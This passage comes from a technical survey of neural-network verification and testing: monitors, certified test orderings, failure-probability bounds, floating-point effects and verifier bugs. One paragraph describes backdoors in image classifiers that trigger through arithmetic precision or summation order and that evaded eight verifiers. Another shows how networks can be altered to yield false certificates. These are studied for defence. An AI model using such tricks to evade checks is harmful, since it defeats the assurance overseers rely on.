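The formal component of *DeepAbstraction* comes from runtime monitors like those in the previous section. *Customizable Reference Runtime Monitoring of Neural Networks using Resolution Boxes* (2021) describes a monitor that gives one of three verdicts. For each predicted class, the monitor uses boxes built around the neuron outputs of inputs the network classified correctly, and other boxes built around those of inputs it misclassified. If a new input's neuron outputs fall only in a "correct" box, the verdict is "accept". If they fall in both kinds of box, the verdict is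 "uncertainty", and in all other cases it is "reject".

Suppose the right answer for the small network is A only when x2 exceeds 0.3. The network correctly classifies (1, 1) and (1, 0.5), whose neuron outputs are (2, 0) and (1.5, 0.5). It wrongly assigns (1, 0.2) and (1, 0.1) to A, with outputs (1.2, 0.8) and (1.1, 0.9). With one box around each pair of outputs, the monitor correctly accepts (1, 0.75) and correctly rejects (1, 0.15). It also rejects (3, 2), which the network classifies correctly, because the outputs (5, 1) lie in neither box.

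DeepAbstraction uses these verdicts to decide which unlabelled inputs a person should label first. Its main claim is that it finds errors near the centres of classes, where other methods find few, as well as near class boundaries. That would address the weakness of uncertainty rankings, which put confident mistakes last. It reports better results than the leading methods of its time, but does not claim to prove anything about the order or about any individual prediction.

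Cheng's *Provably-Robust Runtime Monitoring of Neuron Activation Patterns* states that monitors provide a sound guarantee because they are abstractions of the training data. The word "sound" can mislead here, because the guarantee is only that the boxes contain all the data used to build them. Whether a new input in a "correct" box has the right class must still be estimated statistically.

### What a certified order would require

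CertPri's order would not be certified even if every γ were a proved lower bound. For example, if two inputs have true costs of 0.3 and 0.5, lower bounds of 0.2 and 0.1 are both valid but reverse the order. Certifying the order requires upper bounds as well as lower bounds.

Let d(x) be the distance from x to the nearest input that the network puts in another class. A verifier can prove a lower bound ℓ(x), which is a certified radius. An attack supplies an upper bound u(x) by finding an input in another class and measuring how far away it is. Then x provably comes before y if

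u(x) < ℓ(y),

because d(x) ≤ u(x) < ℓ(y) ≤ d(y). In the same way, y provably comes before x if u(y) < ℓ(x). If the two intervals overlap, so that u(x) > ℓ(y) and u(y) > ℓ(x), the bounds allow either order and prove nothing about which input comes first.

| Input | Proved lower bound | Upper bound from an attack |
|---|---|---|
| a | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| b | 0.015 | 0.04 |
| c | 0.05 | 0.08 |

Both a and b provably precede c, since 0.02 and 0.04 are below 0.05. The order of a and b is unknown, because their distances could be 0.012 and 0.03, or 0.018 and 0.016. To find out, a tester could run a complete verifier on both at a radius of 0.0175. If it finds a counterexample for a and proves robustness for b, then a comes first. Otherwise the tester tries other radii, and if the two distances are equal, the search never ends.

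A tester who only has to select inputs doesn't need a full ranking. With a budget of two labels, the tester can select a and b, which are provably the two inputs closest to a change of class, regardless of which is closer. In general, a selection is certified if the largest upper bound among the selected inputs is below the smallest lower bound among the rest. The tester can therefore focus verification on inputs near the cut-off and leave the others with wide intervals.

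A tester can certify more pairs when the intervals are narrower. In the example from Wu and colleagues, the two limits for one MNIST image differed by a factor of more than 200, and intervals that wide would overlap for nearly every pair. Complete verifiers can produce much narrower intervals on small networks, but they need more computation, as described earlier.

The same approach would work for movement costs. Any change that reaches the target gives a valid upper bound on the cost, so an iterative search for such a change would supply the upper end of the interval, which CertPri lacks. Zheng and colleagues started from this kind of search but set it aside because it was empirical.

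An order based on d would also be guaranteed against attacks. Moving an input by a distance e changes d by at most e, so a tester who suspects tampering can widen every interval by e on each side. In the example, b still precedes c if 0.04 + e < 0.05 − e, which holds for any e below 0.005. The guarantee covers only the order of the distances, so an input that the network confidently misclassifies, far from any boundary, would still be ranked last.

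## Bounding the probability of failure from certificates and selected tests

A network's failure probability is the chance of an error on an input drawn from the operational profile. Even a certified ranking doesn't bound this probability, so it doesn't show how often the network will fail in use. Random tests can bound it without any proof, and a proof can reduce the number of tests that need labels.

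### Random tests without a failure

Suppose that the failure probability is θ or more. A test drawn at random from the operational profile then passes with probability at most 1 − θ, and n independent tests all pass with probability at most (1 − θ)ⁿ. If this number is no more than δ, a run of n passes shows that the failure probability is below θ with confidence 1 − δ. Solving for n gives

n ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − θ).

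For θ = 0.001 and 95 per cent confidence, the tester needs 2,995 tests without a failure, or about 4,740 if the tester plans to tolerate one failure. These numbers do not depend on the size of the network. With no failures, the number at this confidence is always close to 3/θ, so bounding the failure probability at one in a million takes about three million labelled tests.

### Why selected tests break the bound

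The calculation requires every test to have at least a θ probability of finding a failure. Coverage and uncertainty methods choose tests by a fixed rule, so they cannot find failures on inputs that the rule excludes.

Suppose a pool of 10,000 inputs represents the operational profile, and the network is wrong on 200 of them, always with high confidence. A tester labels the 299 inputs on which the network is most uncertain and finds no error. The formula would put the failure probability below 1 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. The true probability is 2 per cent, and repeating the procedure would give the same wrong answer. With 299 random tests, the chance of missing all the errors is about 0.2 per cent.

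A tester can still favour suspicious inputs by drawing them at random with known probabilities. Let p(x) be the probability of meeting input x in use and q(x) the probability of drawing it as a test. Let fail(x) be 1 if the network gets x wrong and 0 otherwise. Then

(1/n) × Σᵢ fail(xᵢ) × p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)

estimates the failure probability without bias, provided that q gives every possible failure some chance of selection.

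Suppose that 1,000 inputs in the pool are uncertain and 9,000 are confident, and the tester draws 100 tests from each group. Each uncertain input gets a weight of 0.2 and each confident one 1.8. If 30 uncertain tests and one confident test fail, the raw failure rate is 15.5 per cent. The weighted estimate is (30 × 0.2 + 1 × 1.8)/200, or 3.9 per cent. *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2021) describes a sampling method by Guerriero and colleagues that also aims to expose many errors while keeping the estimate unbiased.

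Reweighting helps less when no test fails. If no weight exceeds w, a failure probability of θ in use means a failure rate of at least θ/w among the tests, so the tester must replace θ by θ/w in the formula. With w = 1.8, the tester needs 5,391 tests instead of 2,995. In the worst case, all the failures are among the confident inputs, which this tester samples less often.

### Replacing tests with a proof

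Now suppose that a proof shows the network to be correct on a region C, and that an input in use falls in C with probability c. All failures lie outside C, so

failure probability = (1 − c) × (failure rate outside C).

If c is 0.9, a failure rate below 1 per cent outside C means a failure probability below 0.1 per cent overall. Showing this takes 299 failure-free tests instead of 2,995, as long as the tester draws them at random from the inputs in use that fall outside C. In general,

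n ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − θ/(1 − c)).

The proof reduces the number of inputs the tester has to label, but not the number they have to collect. To find 299 random inputs outside C, the tester has to draw about 2,990 inputs from use and set aside the 90 per cent that fall inside.

The bound also requires c, which the tester usually has to estimate. If 9,000 of 10,000 fresh unlabelled inputs fall in C, then by Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on sampling error, c is at least 0.886 with 97.5 per cent confidence. Keeping the overall confidence at 95 per cent then leaves 2.5 per cent for errors in the tests, and the number of tests rises from 299 to 418. The tester can avoid estimating c by drawing 2,995 inputs from use and labelling only those outside C, which will be about 300. The proof already covers the rest, so the original bound applies.

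The proof must establish correctness, not just robustness. If the network is wrong on 0.5 per cent of the inputs in use that fall in C, because the true label changes there, these errors add 0.45 percentage points to the failure probability, so the real limit is 0.55 per cent instead of 0.1 per cent.

For images, the main obstacle is that c is small, because certified balls contain almost no real images besides their own centres. If c is 0.01, the tester still needs 2,965 tests.

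### Reliability from cells

Zhao and colleagues extend this reasoning from one proved region to a division of the whole input space into small cells. If Opᵢ is the probability that an input in use falls in cell i, and λᵢ is the probability that the network misclassifies an input from that cell, the failure probability is

λ = Σᵢ Opᵢ × λᵢ.

The bound in the previous section is the case with two cells, one of which has λᵢ = 0. Zhao and colleagues estimate the terms as follows:

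1. Make the cells smaller than the shortest distance between collected inputs with different labels, so that each cell should have a single true label.
2. Estimate each Opᵢ by smoothing the collected inputs into a probability density.
3. Run the network on random inputs from each cell and count those that get a class other than the cell's true label.
4. Multiply and add.

Few cells contain a labelled input. A cell without one gets the class the network predicts most often in it, on the assumption that the network does better than chance everywhere. A cell with conflicting labels counts as entirely wrong.

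The main example is a challenge from Siemens Mobility, with two classes of points in a square. The closest points of different classes are 0.004013 apart, so Zhao and colleagues divided the square into 62,500 cells of width 0.004. They also made up two similar datasets. The table gives percentages.

| Dataset | Error on test points | Estimated failure probability | Upper bound (97.5% confidence) |
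|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens challenge | 1.80 | 0.489 | 0.490 |
| Sparse points | 8.00 | 0.829 | 0.832 |
| Dense points | 0.79 | 0.525 | 0.525 |

The test error exceeds the upper bound on all three datasets, almost tenfold on the sparse one. If the test points come from the operational profile, the test error is an unbiased estimate of λ, and the gap would cast doubt on Zhao and colleagues' interpretation of the low estimates as a sign that the networks are robust. The treatment of empty cells probably explains part of the gap, because a network that is wrong throughout an empty cell counts as right there.

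The upper bounds are also suspiciously close to the estimates. The model treats the errors in different cells as independent, so they largely cancel out. But the smoothing spreads each collected point over a distance of about 50 cells, so the errors in neighbouring cells are correlated. The results table also contains an error. The variance printed for the Siemens data would give an upper bound of 0.88 per cent, and the published 0.490 follows only if that column holds standard deviations.

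A verifier could replace the sampling in some cells. If it proves the network correct on a share s of a cell, and inputs in use are spread evenly within the cell, then λᵢ is at most 1 − s. (The paper sets λᵢ to s itself, which would give a fully proved cell a failure rate of 1.)

The input space of images has too many cells to examine them all. For MNIST and CIFAR-10, Zhao and colleagues compressed each image to 8 or 16 numbers, divided this smaller space into cells and examined only the most probable ones. They estimated failure probabilities of 3.7 and 23.4 per cent, with no measure of uncertainty. One of their suggestions, counting every unexamined cell as entirely wrong, would give a safe limit. If the examined cells hold 99 per cent of the operational probability, this adds one percentage point.

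Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, extend the model by randomly sampling balls around collected images. They estimate λ as Σ wᵢλᵢ / Σ wᵢ, where wᵢ is the estimated operational probability of ball i. This weighting seems to count common inputs twice. If the images come from the operational profile, as the model assumes, common kinds of image already appear more often in the sample. The correct weight p/q, the operational probability divided by the sampling probability, is then the same for every image.

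Dong and colleagues also show one way to set a target such as θ = 0.001. They use a fault tree to trace the possible causes of an accident, such as an underwater vehicle getting too close to a pipeline, and then to convert a tolerable accident rate into a tolerable misclassification rate. They applied the model to a simulated underwater vehicle and to a real wheeled robot that recognises five traffic signs. Training on attacked images lowered the estimated failure probability for the underwater vehicle. For the robot, the same kind of training cut average precision on the signs from 0.98 to about 0.81, and reliability could suffer according to the model. Measuring robustness alone could have missed this loss.

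### Testing a ball until the answer is settled

The model needs a failure rate for each cell, and PROVERO can supply one with a stated confidence. *Scalable Quantitative Verification For Deep Neural Networks* (Baluta, Chua and colleagues, 2020) presents PROVERO, which decides whether the share of inputs in a ball that violate a property is below a threshold θ. It only needs to run the network on random inputs from the ball.

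Estimating the share directly to within 0.001, with 99 per cent confidence, would take more than 55 million samples. PROVERO starts with checks that need fewer samples. Suppose that the threshold θ is 0.1 and the true share is 0.3. Relatively few samples are enough to tell that the share is above 0.25 rather than below 0.15, and therefore above θ. Baluta and colleagues put the total at 4,246 samples. If the early checks are inconclusive, PROVERO halves the ranges and moves closer to θ. The last check distinguishes shares below θ from shares above θ + η, where η is a tolerance set by the user. PROVERO divides the permitted error probability δ among all the checks, so the final answer is wrong with probability at most δ.

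Because of the tolerance, a "yes" guarantees only that the share is at most θ + η. In one set of MNIST experiments, θ was 0.0001 and η was 0.001, so the guaranteed limit was 0.0011, eleven times the nominal threshold. PROVERO used 80,424 samples per image on average. If every sample passes, the formula for failure-free tests gives the same limit with 4,185 samples. Unlike that formula, PROVERO can also give an answer when some samples fail.

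Baluta and colleagues ran PROVERO on 38 networks, the largest with almost 50 million hidden units. PROVERO is much less useful against an attacker, who doesn't choose inputs at random. If a network's margin depends equally on all 784 pixels of an image, and an attacker changes every pixel by r in the worst direction, the changes add up to 784r. Random changes of up to r mostly cancel, and only 1 per cent of them add up to more than about 38r in that direction. For this network, a radius at which 1 per cent of the ball violates the property is therefore about 21 times the distance to a change of class.

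Experiments agree with this calculation. In *Towards Practical Robustness Analysis for DNNs based on PAC-Model Learning*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2021) used PROVERO to estimate radii on 12 MNIST networks. Most of the radii were above 100 on a pixel scale of 0 to 255, and attacks found misclassified inputs well inside them.

### Learning a simple model of the ball

DeepPAC, the alternative that Li and colleagues propose, also samples the ball but uses the class scores as well as the predicted class. It fits a linear (affine) function to the difference between two scores and records the largest error e of the fit. If the fitted function stays more than e on the safe side everywhere in the ball, which is easy to check, DeepPAC declares the network robust there. With v unknowns in the fit,

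K ≥ (2/ε) × (ln(1/δ) + v)

samples guarantee, with confidence 1 − δ, that the error exceeds e on at most a share ε of the ball.

Near (1, 1), the small network from the earlier sections has the margin m = (x1 + x2) − ReLU(x1 − x2). The fit has four unknowns, three coefficients and e, so ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.001 require 2,182 samples. For a square of radius r centred at (1, 1), the best fit is close to x1/2 + 3x2/2 − r/2, and e is about r/2. The fitted margin minus e is then at least 2 − 3r, which is positive for r below 2/3. Linear bounds certified the same radius for all inputs in the square, while DeepPAC's guarantee may not hold for up to 1 per cent of them.

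A full fit for an MNIST network has about 7,000 unknowns and would need 1.4 million samples. DeepPAC therefore makes a rough fit first, fixes most of the coefficients and refits only the largest ones on new samples. With 121,600 samples per image, it analysed two ImageNet networks of 25.6 million parameters at a radius of 4/255. When it considered all 1,000 classes, it declared one network robust on 10 of 50 images and the other on 6, in about 13 minutes each. On the MNIST networks, most of the radii it estimated fell between the largest radius that a sound verifier could prove and the smallest at which an attack succeeded. This makes DeepPAC a better estimator of the true radius than PROVERO, but neither proves that a ball contains no counterexample.

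Li and colleagues also compared DeepPAC's radii with the DeepGini scores of the same images. The correlations ranged from −0.36 to −0.74, so more uncertain inputs tended to have smaller radii. They see this as a promising route to "test selection with guarantee". The guarantee would cover the share of violations in each ball, but not how many errors the selected tests find or how often the network fails elsewhere.

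### Listing safe regions by sampling

A bound for a whole domain has to cover many regions. *Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees* (Marzari, Corsi et al., 2023) introduces ε-ProVe, a method that builds a list of safe regions from samples. It runs the network on n random points in a region, then lists the region as safe if all the points satisfy the property and as unsafe if they all violate it. Otherwise it splits the region in two and repeats the process on each part, down to a minimum size.

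The guarantee comes from a 1942 result by the statistician Samuel Wilks and has the same form as the bound for failure-free tests. If n points all pass, at most a share θ of the region is unsafe, with confidence 1 − (1 − θ)ⁿ. For θ = 0.005 and 99.9 per cent confidence, one region takes 1,379 points. Making the statement about 10,000 regions together takes only about 3,200 points in each, because the number grows with the logarithm of the number of regions. (Marzari and colleagues count only the regions that the method lists. Strictly, the count should include every region it tests, since each could pass by luck, but doubling the count adds only about 140 points.)

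For a network with two inputs, ε-ProVe took 0.4 seconds to list safe regions covering 78.5 per cent of the domain. An exact count took almost four hours and gave 79.1 per cent. On one of the five-input ACAS Xu networks, the listed regions covered 97.5 per cent of the domain, and the safe share estimated from a million random samples was 99.3 per cent. The networks with the most inputs, 22, steered a robot.

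A tester can't treat these regions as proved. Each may be up to 0.5 per cent unsafe by volume, which is five times a target of 0.1 per cent. The inputs that occur in use could also be concentrated in the unsafe part. Drawing the points in each region from the operational profile would fix the second problem but not the first.

### Guaranteed ranges from safe and unsafe hulls

Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation*, use a sound verifier instead of samples to decide whether a region is safe. They assume that the inputs follow a known Gaussian distribution, which makes the probability of any box, or "hull", easy to calculate. Then

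total probability of safe hulls ≤ probability of safety ≤ 1 − total probability of unsafe hulls.

Suppose that inputs to the small network vary around (1, 0.5) with a standard deviation of 0.25 in each coordinate, and that class A is the safe output. The box with x1 from 0 to 2 and x2 from 0.05 to 1.5 is entirely in A and has a probability of 0.964. The box with the same x1 range and x2 from −0.5 to −0.05 is entirely in B and has a probability of 0.014. The probability of safety therefore lies between 0.964 and 1 − 0.014 = 0.986. The true value is 0.977, and splitting the strip that lies between the boxes would narrow the range.

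The method still uses samples to decide where to split. It draws points in the most probable undecided hull, keeps mainly those whose outputs are close to the safety limit, and fits a regression tree to them. The tree's cuts tend to follow the boundary and leave large hulls on either side. A poor sample slows the search but can't invalidate the range, since the verifier checks every hull.

On nine ACAS Xu networks, the ranges were 0.015 to 0.076 wide, and each took less than seven minutes to compute in parallel. For a rocket-landing controller with nine inputs, they were 0.08 to 0.65 wide. In theory, the method can make the range as narrow as the user likes. However, the experiments stopped once each undecided hull was small, and many small hulls can add up to a large probability. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the number of hulls can still grow very rapidly as inputs are added.

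Where the method works, it proves a large region safe, as the combined bound requires. For one ACAS Xu network, the safe hulls had a total probability of at least 98.47 per cent. If 45 random tests from the remaining 1.53 per cent all passed, the probability of an unsafe output would be below 0.1 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. But these tests need no labels, because the safety property is a formula, so a tester could instead run millions of them over the whole domain. The combined bound saves the most effort when tests need human labels, but those are usually image tasks, which have far too many inputs for the hull method.

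### Comparing networks on part of a test set

A developer choosing between networks may need only a comparison rather than an absolute bound. Racing methods verify the candidates on the same inputs, a few inputs at a time, and drop a candidate once its results are clearly worse.

Suppose that a developer verifies two networks on n random inputs from a large test set and finds that the shares of inputs certified differ by g. By Hoeffding's inequality, the network with the higher share also has the higher share on the whole set, with 95 per cent confidence, if n is more than 8.8/g². A difference of 20 percentage points requires 220 inputs. The two CIFAR-10 networks in Ladner and colleagues' experiment differed by 5.76 points, which requires about 2,640 of the 10,000 images. If the developer checks the result several times during verification, each check needs a stricter limit, so ten checks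 would raise the requirement for a 20-point difference from 220 inputs to 335.

The inputs must again be a random sample. Verifying the inputs with the smallest margins first may expose weak networks sooner, but the shares then no longer represent the whole set. When timeouts obscure a comparison, as they did for those two networks, racing also can't settle it, because it estimates only what the verifier proves.

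### Which guarantee is achievable

Bensalem and colleagues aim for a statistical guarantee because they consider the environment too uncertain for a deterministic one. Their reasoning is convincing for a car on a public road but too sweeping for a closed domain, such as the simulated road for which Yang and Rinard bounded every error.

They also doubt that a network can reach the required reliability by itself, because its failures are so easy to find. They would therefore guarantee the reliability of the network combined with a box-based runtime monitor like the one in the previous section. A monitor that rejected every input would be safe but useless, so they want both a limit on the error rate in each box and the probability that a future input falls in one of the boxes.

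Bensalem and colleagues leave combining these numbers to future work, but the cell formula suggests a simple way to do it. If accepted inputs fall in box b with probability a_b, and the error rate there is at most ε_b, the error rate among accepted inputs is at most Σ a_b × ε_b. Showing with 95 per cent overall confidence that the error rate is at most 0.1 per cent in each of 100 boxes takes 7,598 fresh, failure-free tests per box, or about 760,000 in total. Showing only that the overall error rate is within the same limit requires 2,995 failure-free tests on accepted inputs drawn at random, without regard to boxes.

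## Where a certificate stops applying to the deployed system

A proof about a network can be correct and still not describe the deployed system. It relies on assumptions about the true labels, the computer's arithmetic, the verifier's code, how inputs vary and which version of the network is deployed. If one of these assumptions is false, any certified ball, proved region or failure-probability bound that depends on it may be invalid.

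### When the right answer changes inside the ball

Researchers speak of excessive invariance when the right answer changes but the prediction stays the same. A certified ball does not rule this out.

The shape of the ball makes this more likely than it sounds. In an image of 784 pixels with values from 0 to 1, brightening every pixel by 0.1 is a faint change, but it moves the image a straight-line distance of √784 × 0.1 = 2.8. A ball of that radius also contains images in which seven pixels have changed from black to white, a distance of √7 ≈ 2.65. Seven white pixels might close the top of a handwritten 4 and turn it into a 9. A network certified at radius 2.8 would still classify that image as a 4, so an attack that searches for a change of class would find nothing.

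Requiring robustness also limits how accurate any classifier can be. Suppose the inputs in use are spread evenly along the line x1 = 1, with x2 from −1 to 1, and the right answer is A for positive x2 and B for negative x2. The small network from the earlier sections is right everywhere on this line. If we also require a robust radius of 0.1, the balls around inputs of different classes cannot overlap, so the inputs that are correct and robust in class A must lie at least 0.2 away from those in class B. This gap takes up at least a tenth of the line, so no classifier can be both correct and robust on more than 90 per cent of it. At a radius of 0.2, the limit is 80 per cent.

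Zhang and Sun (2024) study this limit for real data using the Bayes error, which is the error rate of the best possible classifier. It is above zero when some inputs have ambiguous labels, such as a scrawl that could be a 4 or a 9. Robustness requires a classifier to treat each input like its neighbours, some of which belong to other classes, so it raises the lowest achievable error. A certified share well below 100 per cent therefore need not mean that the network or the verifier is poor.

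Testers can reduce the risk by choosing a radius below half the smallest distance between inputs with different labels. For the CIFAR-10 training images that Yang and colleagues measured, this limit is 0.106 in the maximum norm. But a dataset may not contain an altered image like the closed 4. A person would have to check for such cases by looking at strongly altered images from some of the balls.

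### Exact proofs and rounded arithmetic

Most proofs assume exact arithmetic, but a deployed network uses floating-point numbers, which have a limited number of digits. Near one million, neighbouring 32-bit floating-point numbers are 0.0625 apart, and the computer rounds any value in between to one of them.

Suppose a developer adds 1,000,000 to both class scores of the small network and then subtracts it again. In exact arithmetic this changes nothing, and 0.03 is a valid certified radius at (1, 0.04). The input (1, 0.02) lies inside that ball and has scores 1.02 and 0.98. After the addition, both scores round to 1,000,001, so the subtraction leaves a tie. The deployed network still predicts A at the centre of the ball.

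Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, used the same trick against a formally verified certifier by Tobler and colleagues, which computes in exact fractions. Murray added a million to every neuron in the last hidden layer of an MNIST network and cancelled it in the next layer. Accuracy fell only from 98.40 to 98.33 per cent, and the certifier still certified 9,549 of the 10,000 test images at a Euclidean radius of 0.3. For 24 of the certified images, Murray found another image within the radius that the deployed network put in a different class. On a CIFAR-10 network with a larger constant, 370 of the certificates issued, or 7.9 per cent, were false.

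On the unaltered networks, the same search found no false certificates at the standard radii. A different search found some, but only at radii between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶. Rounding is therefore a minor concern for an honestly trained 32-bit network. But a certifier working in exact arithmetic cannot tell an altered network from the original, because the two have the same Lipschitz constants and almost the same margins.

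A larger Lipschitz constant would not help, since rounding can shift the output by a fixed amount however close two inputs are. Murray's own certifier instead adds a separate allowance for rounding. It certifies an input x at radius ε if

margin(x) > L × ε + E,

where L is a Lipschitz constant for the margin and E limits the combined effect of rounding at x and elsewhere in the ball. This certifier rejected every certificate that Murray had shown to be false. The table gives the percentage of test inputs certified on five of the six networks, all running in 32-bit arithmetic.

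| Data | Exact arithmetic assumed | Worst-case rounding | Measured rounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 95.74 | 95.50 | 95.65 |
| Fashion MNIST | 83.65 | 82.16 | 82.98 |
| CIFAR-10 | 46.12 | 18.90 | 32.95 |
| HIGGS (particle physics) | 82.88 | 76.76 | 81.62 |
| EMNIST characters, 62 classes | 86.17 | 85.01 | 85.66 |

For the last column, the certifier also runs the network in 64-bit arithmetic and uses the measurements to tighten E. Rounding errors grow with the size of the numbers, and CIFAR-10 pixel vectors are large compared with the radius. The EMNIST network has the same architecture as the CIFAR-10 network but loses only about one percentage point.

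Certifying an image this way took 2 to 16 milliseconds on a laptop, so 10,000 images would take less than three minutes after a one-off calculation for the network. However, the method certified nothing in 16-bit arithmetic. This is a serious gap because many large networks run at that precision or lower.

Rounding also depends on the order of the additions. In 32-bit arithmetic, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ gives 0, because the 1 is lost in the first addition, but 2²⁴ − 2²⁴ + 1 gives 1. Szász and colleagues built neurons that detect such differences and used them to switch on a backdoor that changes the network's predictions. One of their MNIST networks classified 98.11 per cent of test images correctly in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11 per cent in 32-bit arithmetic. On one graphics processor, another network had an accuracy of 0.11 per cent when images were processed one at a time and 98.11 per cent when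 they were processed in batches of ten.

All eight verifiers tested on the backdoored networks missed the backdoor that depends on precision and the hardest of the three that depend on order. The second miss is less alarming than the first, because none of the eight environments tested triggered that backdoor.

Szász and colleagues show what a remedy would need but do not offer a finished one. Interval bounds are valid for the deployed network if the verifier uses the same precision, rounding rules and order of additions. The developer would have to fix these in advance, which is difficult on hardware that adds numbers in a varying order. Ordinary testing is a useful complement because these backdoors ruin almost every prediction, so a few labelled tests on the deployed system would expose them at once. A backdoor that was also triggered only by a rare input could escape both the tests and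 the proof.

### Bugs in the verifier

A bug in a verifier can make it report a false property as proved. Xie and Zhang (2022), in *DeepGalaxy*, gave the same queries to the verifiers Marabou, ERAN and Neurify and looked for disagreements. They generated queries by altering either a small MNIST network (for example, shuffling a neuron's weights) or the property (for example, raising the radius from 0.1 to 0.15).

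Xie and Zhang reported two bugs in Marabou, two in ERAN and one in Neurify. ERAN's developers confirmed both of theirs and fixed one, but the Marabou and Neurify bugs remained unconfirmed. Xie and Zhang count crashes as bugs, so some of the five may never have produced a false proof. Comparing verifiers also cannot reveal a mistake they all share.

Queries with known answers avoid this problem. Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances*, build networks that are robust by design. One of their building blocks is the function

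t + ReLU(a − x) + ReLU(x − b),

which equals t for every x between a and b. If the ball keeps x in that range, the rest of the network always receives the same number, so its prediction cannot change, however large it is. The table shows how five verifiers did on 225 robust queries.

| Verifier | Proved robust | Wrongly reported as not robust | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 193 | 0 | 32 |
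| NeuralSAT | 188 | 2 | 35 |
| PyRAT | 160 | 0 | 65 |
| Marabou | 122 | 5 | 98 |
| nnenum | 102 | 1 | 122 |

Many of the eight wrong answers came from numerical tolerances, for instance when the radius was 99.9 per cent of the exact radius. If the verifier supplies its counterexample, a tester can catch such an error by running the network on that input.

A false proof is harder to notice. Troxell and colleagues found a bug that produced false proofs when they tried a verifier on networks that were not robust. To prove that a network predicts class A throughout a ball of inputs, a verifier must rule out every other class. Under certain settings, this verifier kept only the result for the last class it checked. If B could score higher than A somewhere in the ball but C could not, and C came last, the verifier reported the network as robust. Its developers have since fixed the bug.

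Some of the known answers may also be wrong. Twenty-two of the 225 queries use polynomials instead of ReLUs. For these, Troxell and colleagues searched for a class boundary inside the ball from 50 random starting points and labelled the query robust if they found none. A failed search is good evidence of robustness but doesn't prove it.

One can also verify the verifier. Singh, Sarita and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Verification of Soundness of DNN Certifiers*, present ProveSound, which checks the rules that verifiers use to pass bounds through a network. One such rule is the straight line above an unstable ReLU. If z ranges from l to u, with l negative and u positive, the rule is

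ReLU(z) ≤ u × (z − l) / (u − l).

ProveSound turns the rule into a formula and uses a solver to prove it for all values of z, l and u. Suppose a designer forgot the "− l" in the numerator. With l = −1 and u = 1, the faulty rule gives an upper limit of 0.5 at z = 1, where the true value is 1, so the solver would find a counterexample. For two new variants of an existing verifier, checking the ReLU rule took about three seconds or less. The results hold for networks with any number of layers, but the user must set a maximum layer width. Singh and colleagues tried widths up to 8,192 neurons.

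ProveSound checks a verifier's mathematics but not its code, and it doesn't address rounding because its formulas use exact real numbers. Tobler and colleagues verified their certifier itself, but they assumed that the network runs in exact arithmetic. Murray accounts for rounding and has a machine-checked theory, but the certifier is about 2,000 lines of unverified Python. Until one tool covers the mathematics, the code and rounding, it is sensible to check any proof that matters with a second verifier that has independent code.

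### Changes that a pixel ball leaves out

Fog or a slight rotation can change a photograph's pixel values a lot without changing what it shows. *Precise and Generalized Robustness Certification for Neural Networks* (Yuan, Wang and Su, 2023) gives the example of a four-pixel image with values 0, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8. A quarter turn changes these to 0.4, 0, 0.8 and 0.2. The largest change to any pixel is 0.6, about 19 times the typical radius for CIFAR-10, and a ball of that radius would contain a vast number of unrelated images.

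Their framework, GCERT, describes such changes with a generative model, a network G that turns a short list of numbers z into an image. They retrain the generator so that moving z in one direction v changes a single feature smoothly, such as the weather or whether a person's eyes are open. The images to certify are then

G(z + δ × v), for every δ from 0 to a chosen maximum.

The verifier treats the generator and the classifier as one network in which only δ varies. If both consist of ReLU layers, the output is a chain of straight segments, which the verifier can compute exactly. For a fixed number of layers, the computation grows only polynomially with the width of the network, whereas complete verification of a whole region can grow exponentially.

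Suppose a generator for the small network produces the inputs (1, 1 − 1.5δ) for δ between 0 and 1. The margin in favour of A is 2 − 3δ, so the class is A for every δ below 2/3. GCERT can certify the network up to any strength δ below 2/3, or report that the prediction stays A on 67 per cent of the segment.

The proof covers the images the generator produces, which may differ from what a camera records in real fog. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that GCERT cannot certify changes the generator never saw in training. A generator trained only on faces with closed eyes, for example, could not represent eyes opening. They suggest adding images that show the missing change and retraining the generator, but someone must first think of that change. If fog and low sun can vary independently, the images no longer lie along one line, so the efficient calculation does not directly apply.

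*TestifAI* (Arif, Hartung and colleagues, 2026) uses testing to handle combined disturbances. Three kinds of disturbance, such as blur, contrast and scale, with six levels each including "none", give 216 combinations. One is the undisturbed case, 15 involve one disturbance, 75 involve two and 125 involve all three. TestifAI runs the tests with one or two disturbances and predicts the results of the rest.

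If the disturbances act independently, the predicted accuracy under all of them is the product of the accuracies under each one. For example, if a network is right on 90 per cent of images with only the first disturbance, 80 per cent with only the second and 70 per cent with only the third, it should be right on 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 50.4 per cent with all three. To allow for interactions, TestifAI trains a random forest, a standard prediction method that combines many decision trees, on the tests it has run. On five image and language tasks, it estimated overall robustness to combinations of three and four disturbances with an error below 7 per cent, and it ran the network 60 to 80 per cent fewer times.

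These are estimates, and they can miss a failure that appears only when three disturbances coincide. Suppose the small network receives the input (1, 0.5), where its margin is 1, and each of three disturbances lowers x2 by 0.2. The margin is 0.6 after one disturbance and 0.2 after two, so every test with one or two disturbances passes. The product rule then predicts that the network will also pass with all three, but the margin falls to −0.2 and the class changes to B. A tester who recorded the margins in this example would have seen them shrink, which pass rates alone don't show. TestifAI also tests only fixed levels of each disturbance, so it could miss a peak between two levels, like the peaks Ghalan and colleagues found in their steering networks.

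### Retraining and wider input domains

Developers often retrain a network after finding new kinds of input, and a proof about the old network does not apply to the new one. Even if the network stays the same, the proof does not cover inputs outside its original domain. *Continuous Safety Verification of Neural Networks* (Cheng and Yan, 2020) shows when part of an old proof can be reused.

The method relies on the sets that a verifier computes at each layer. Suppose the old proof shows that all inputs in the original domain lead into a set S₂ after the second layer, and that everything in S₂ leads to a safe output. If the inputs in the wider domain also lead into S₂, the rest of the old proof covers them, so the verifier only has to analyse the first two layers.

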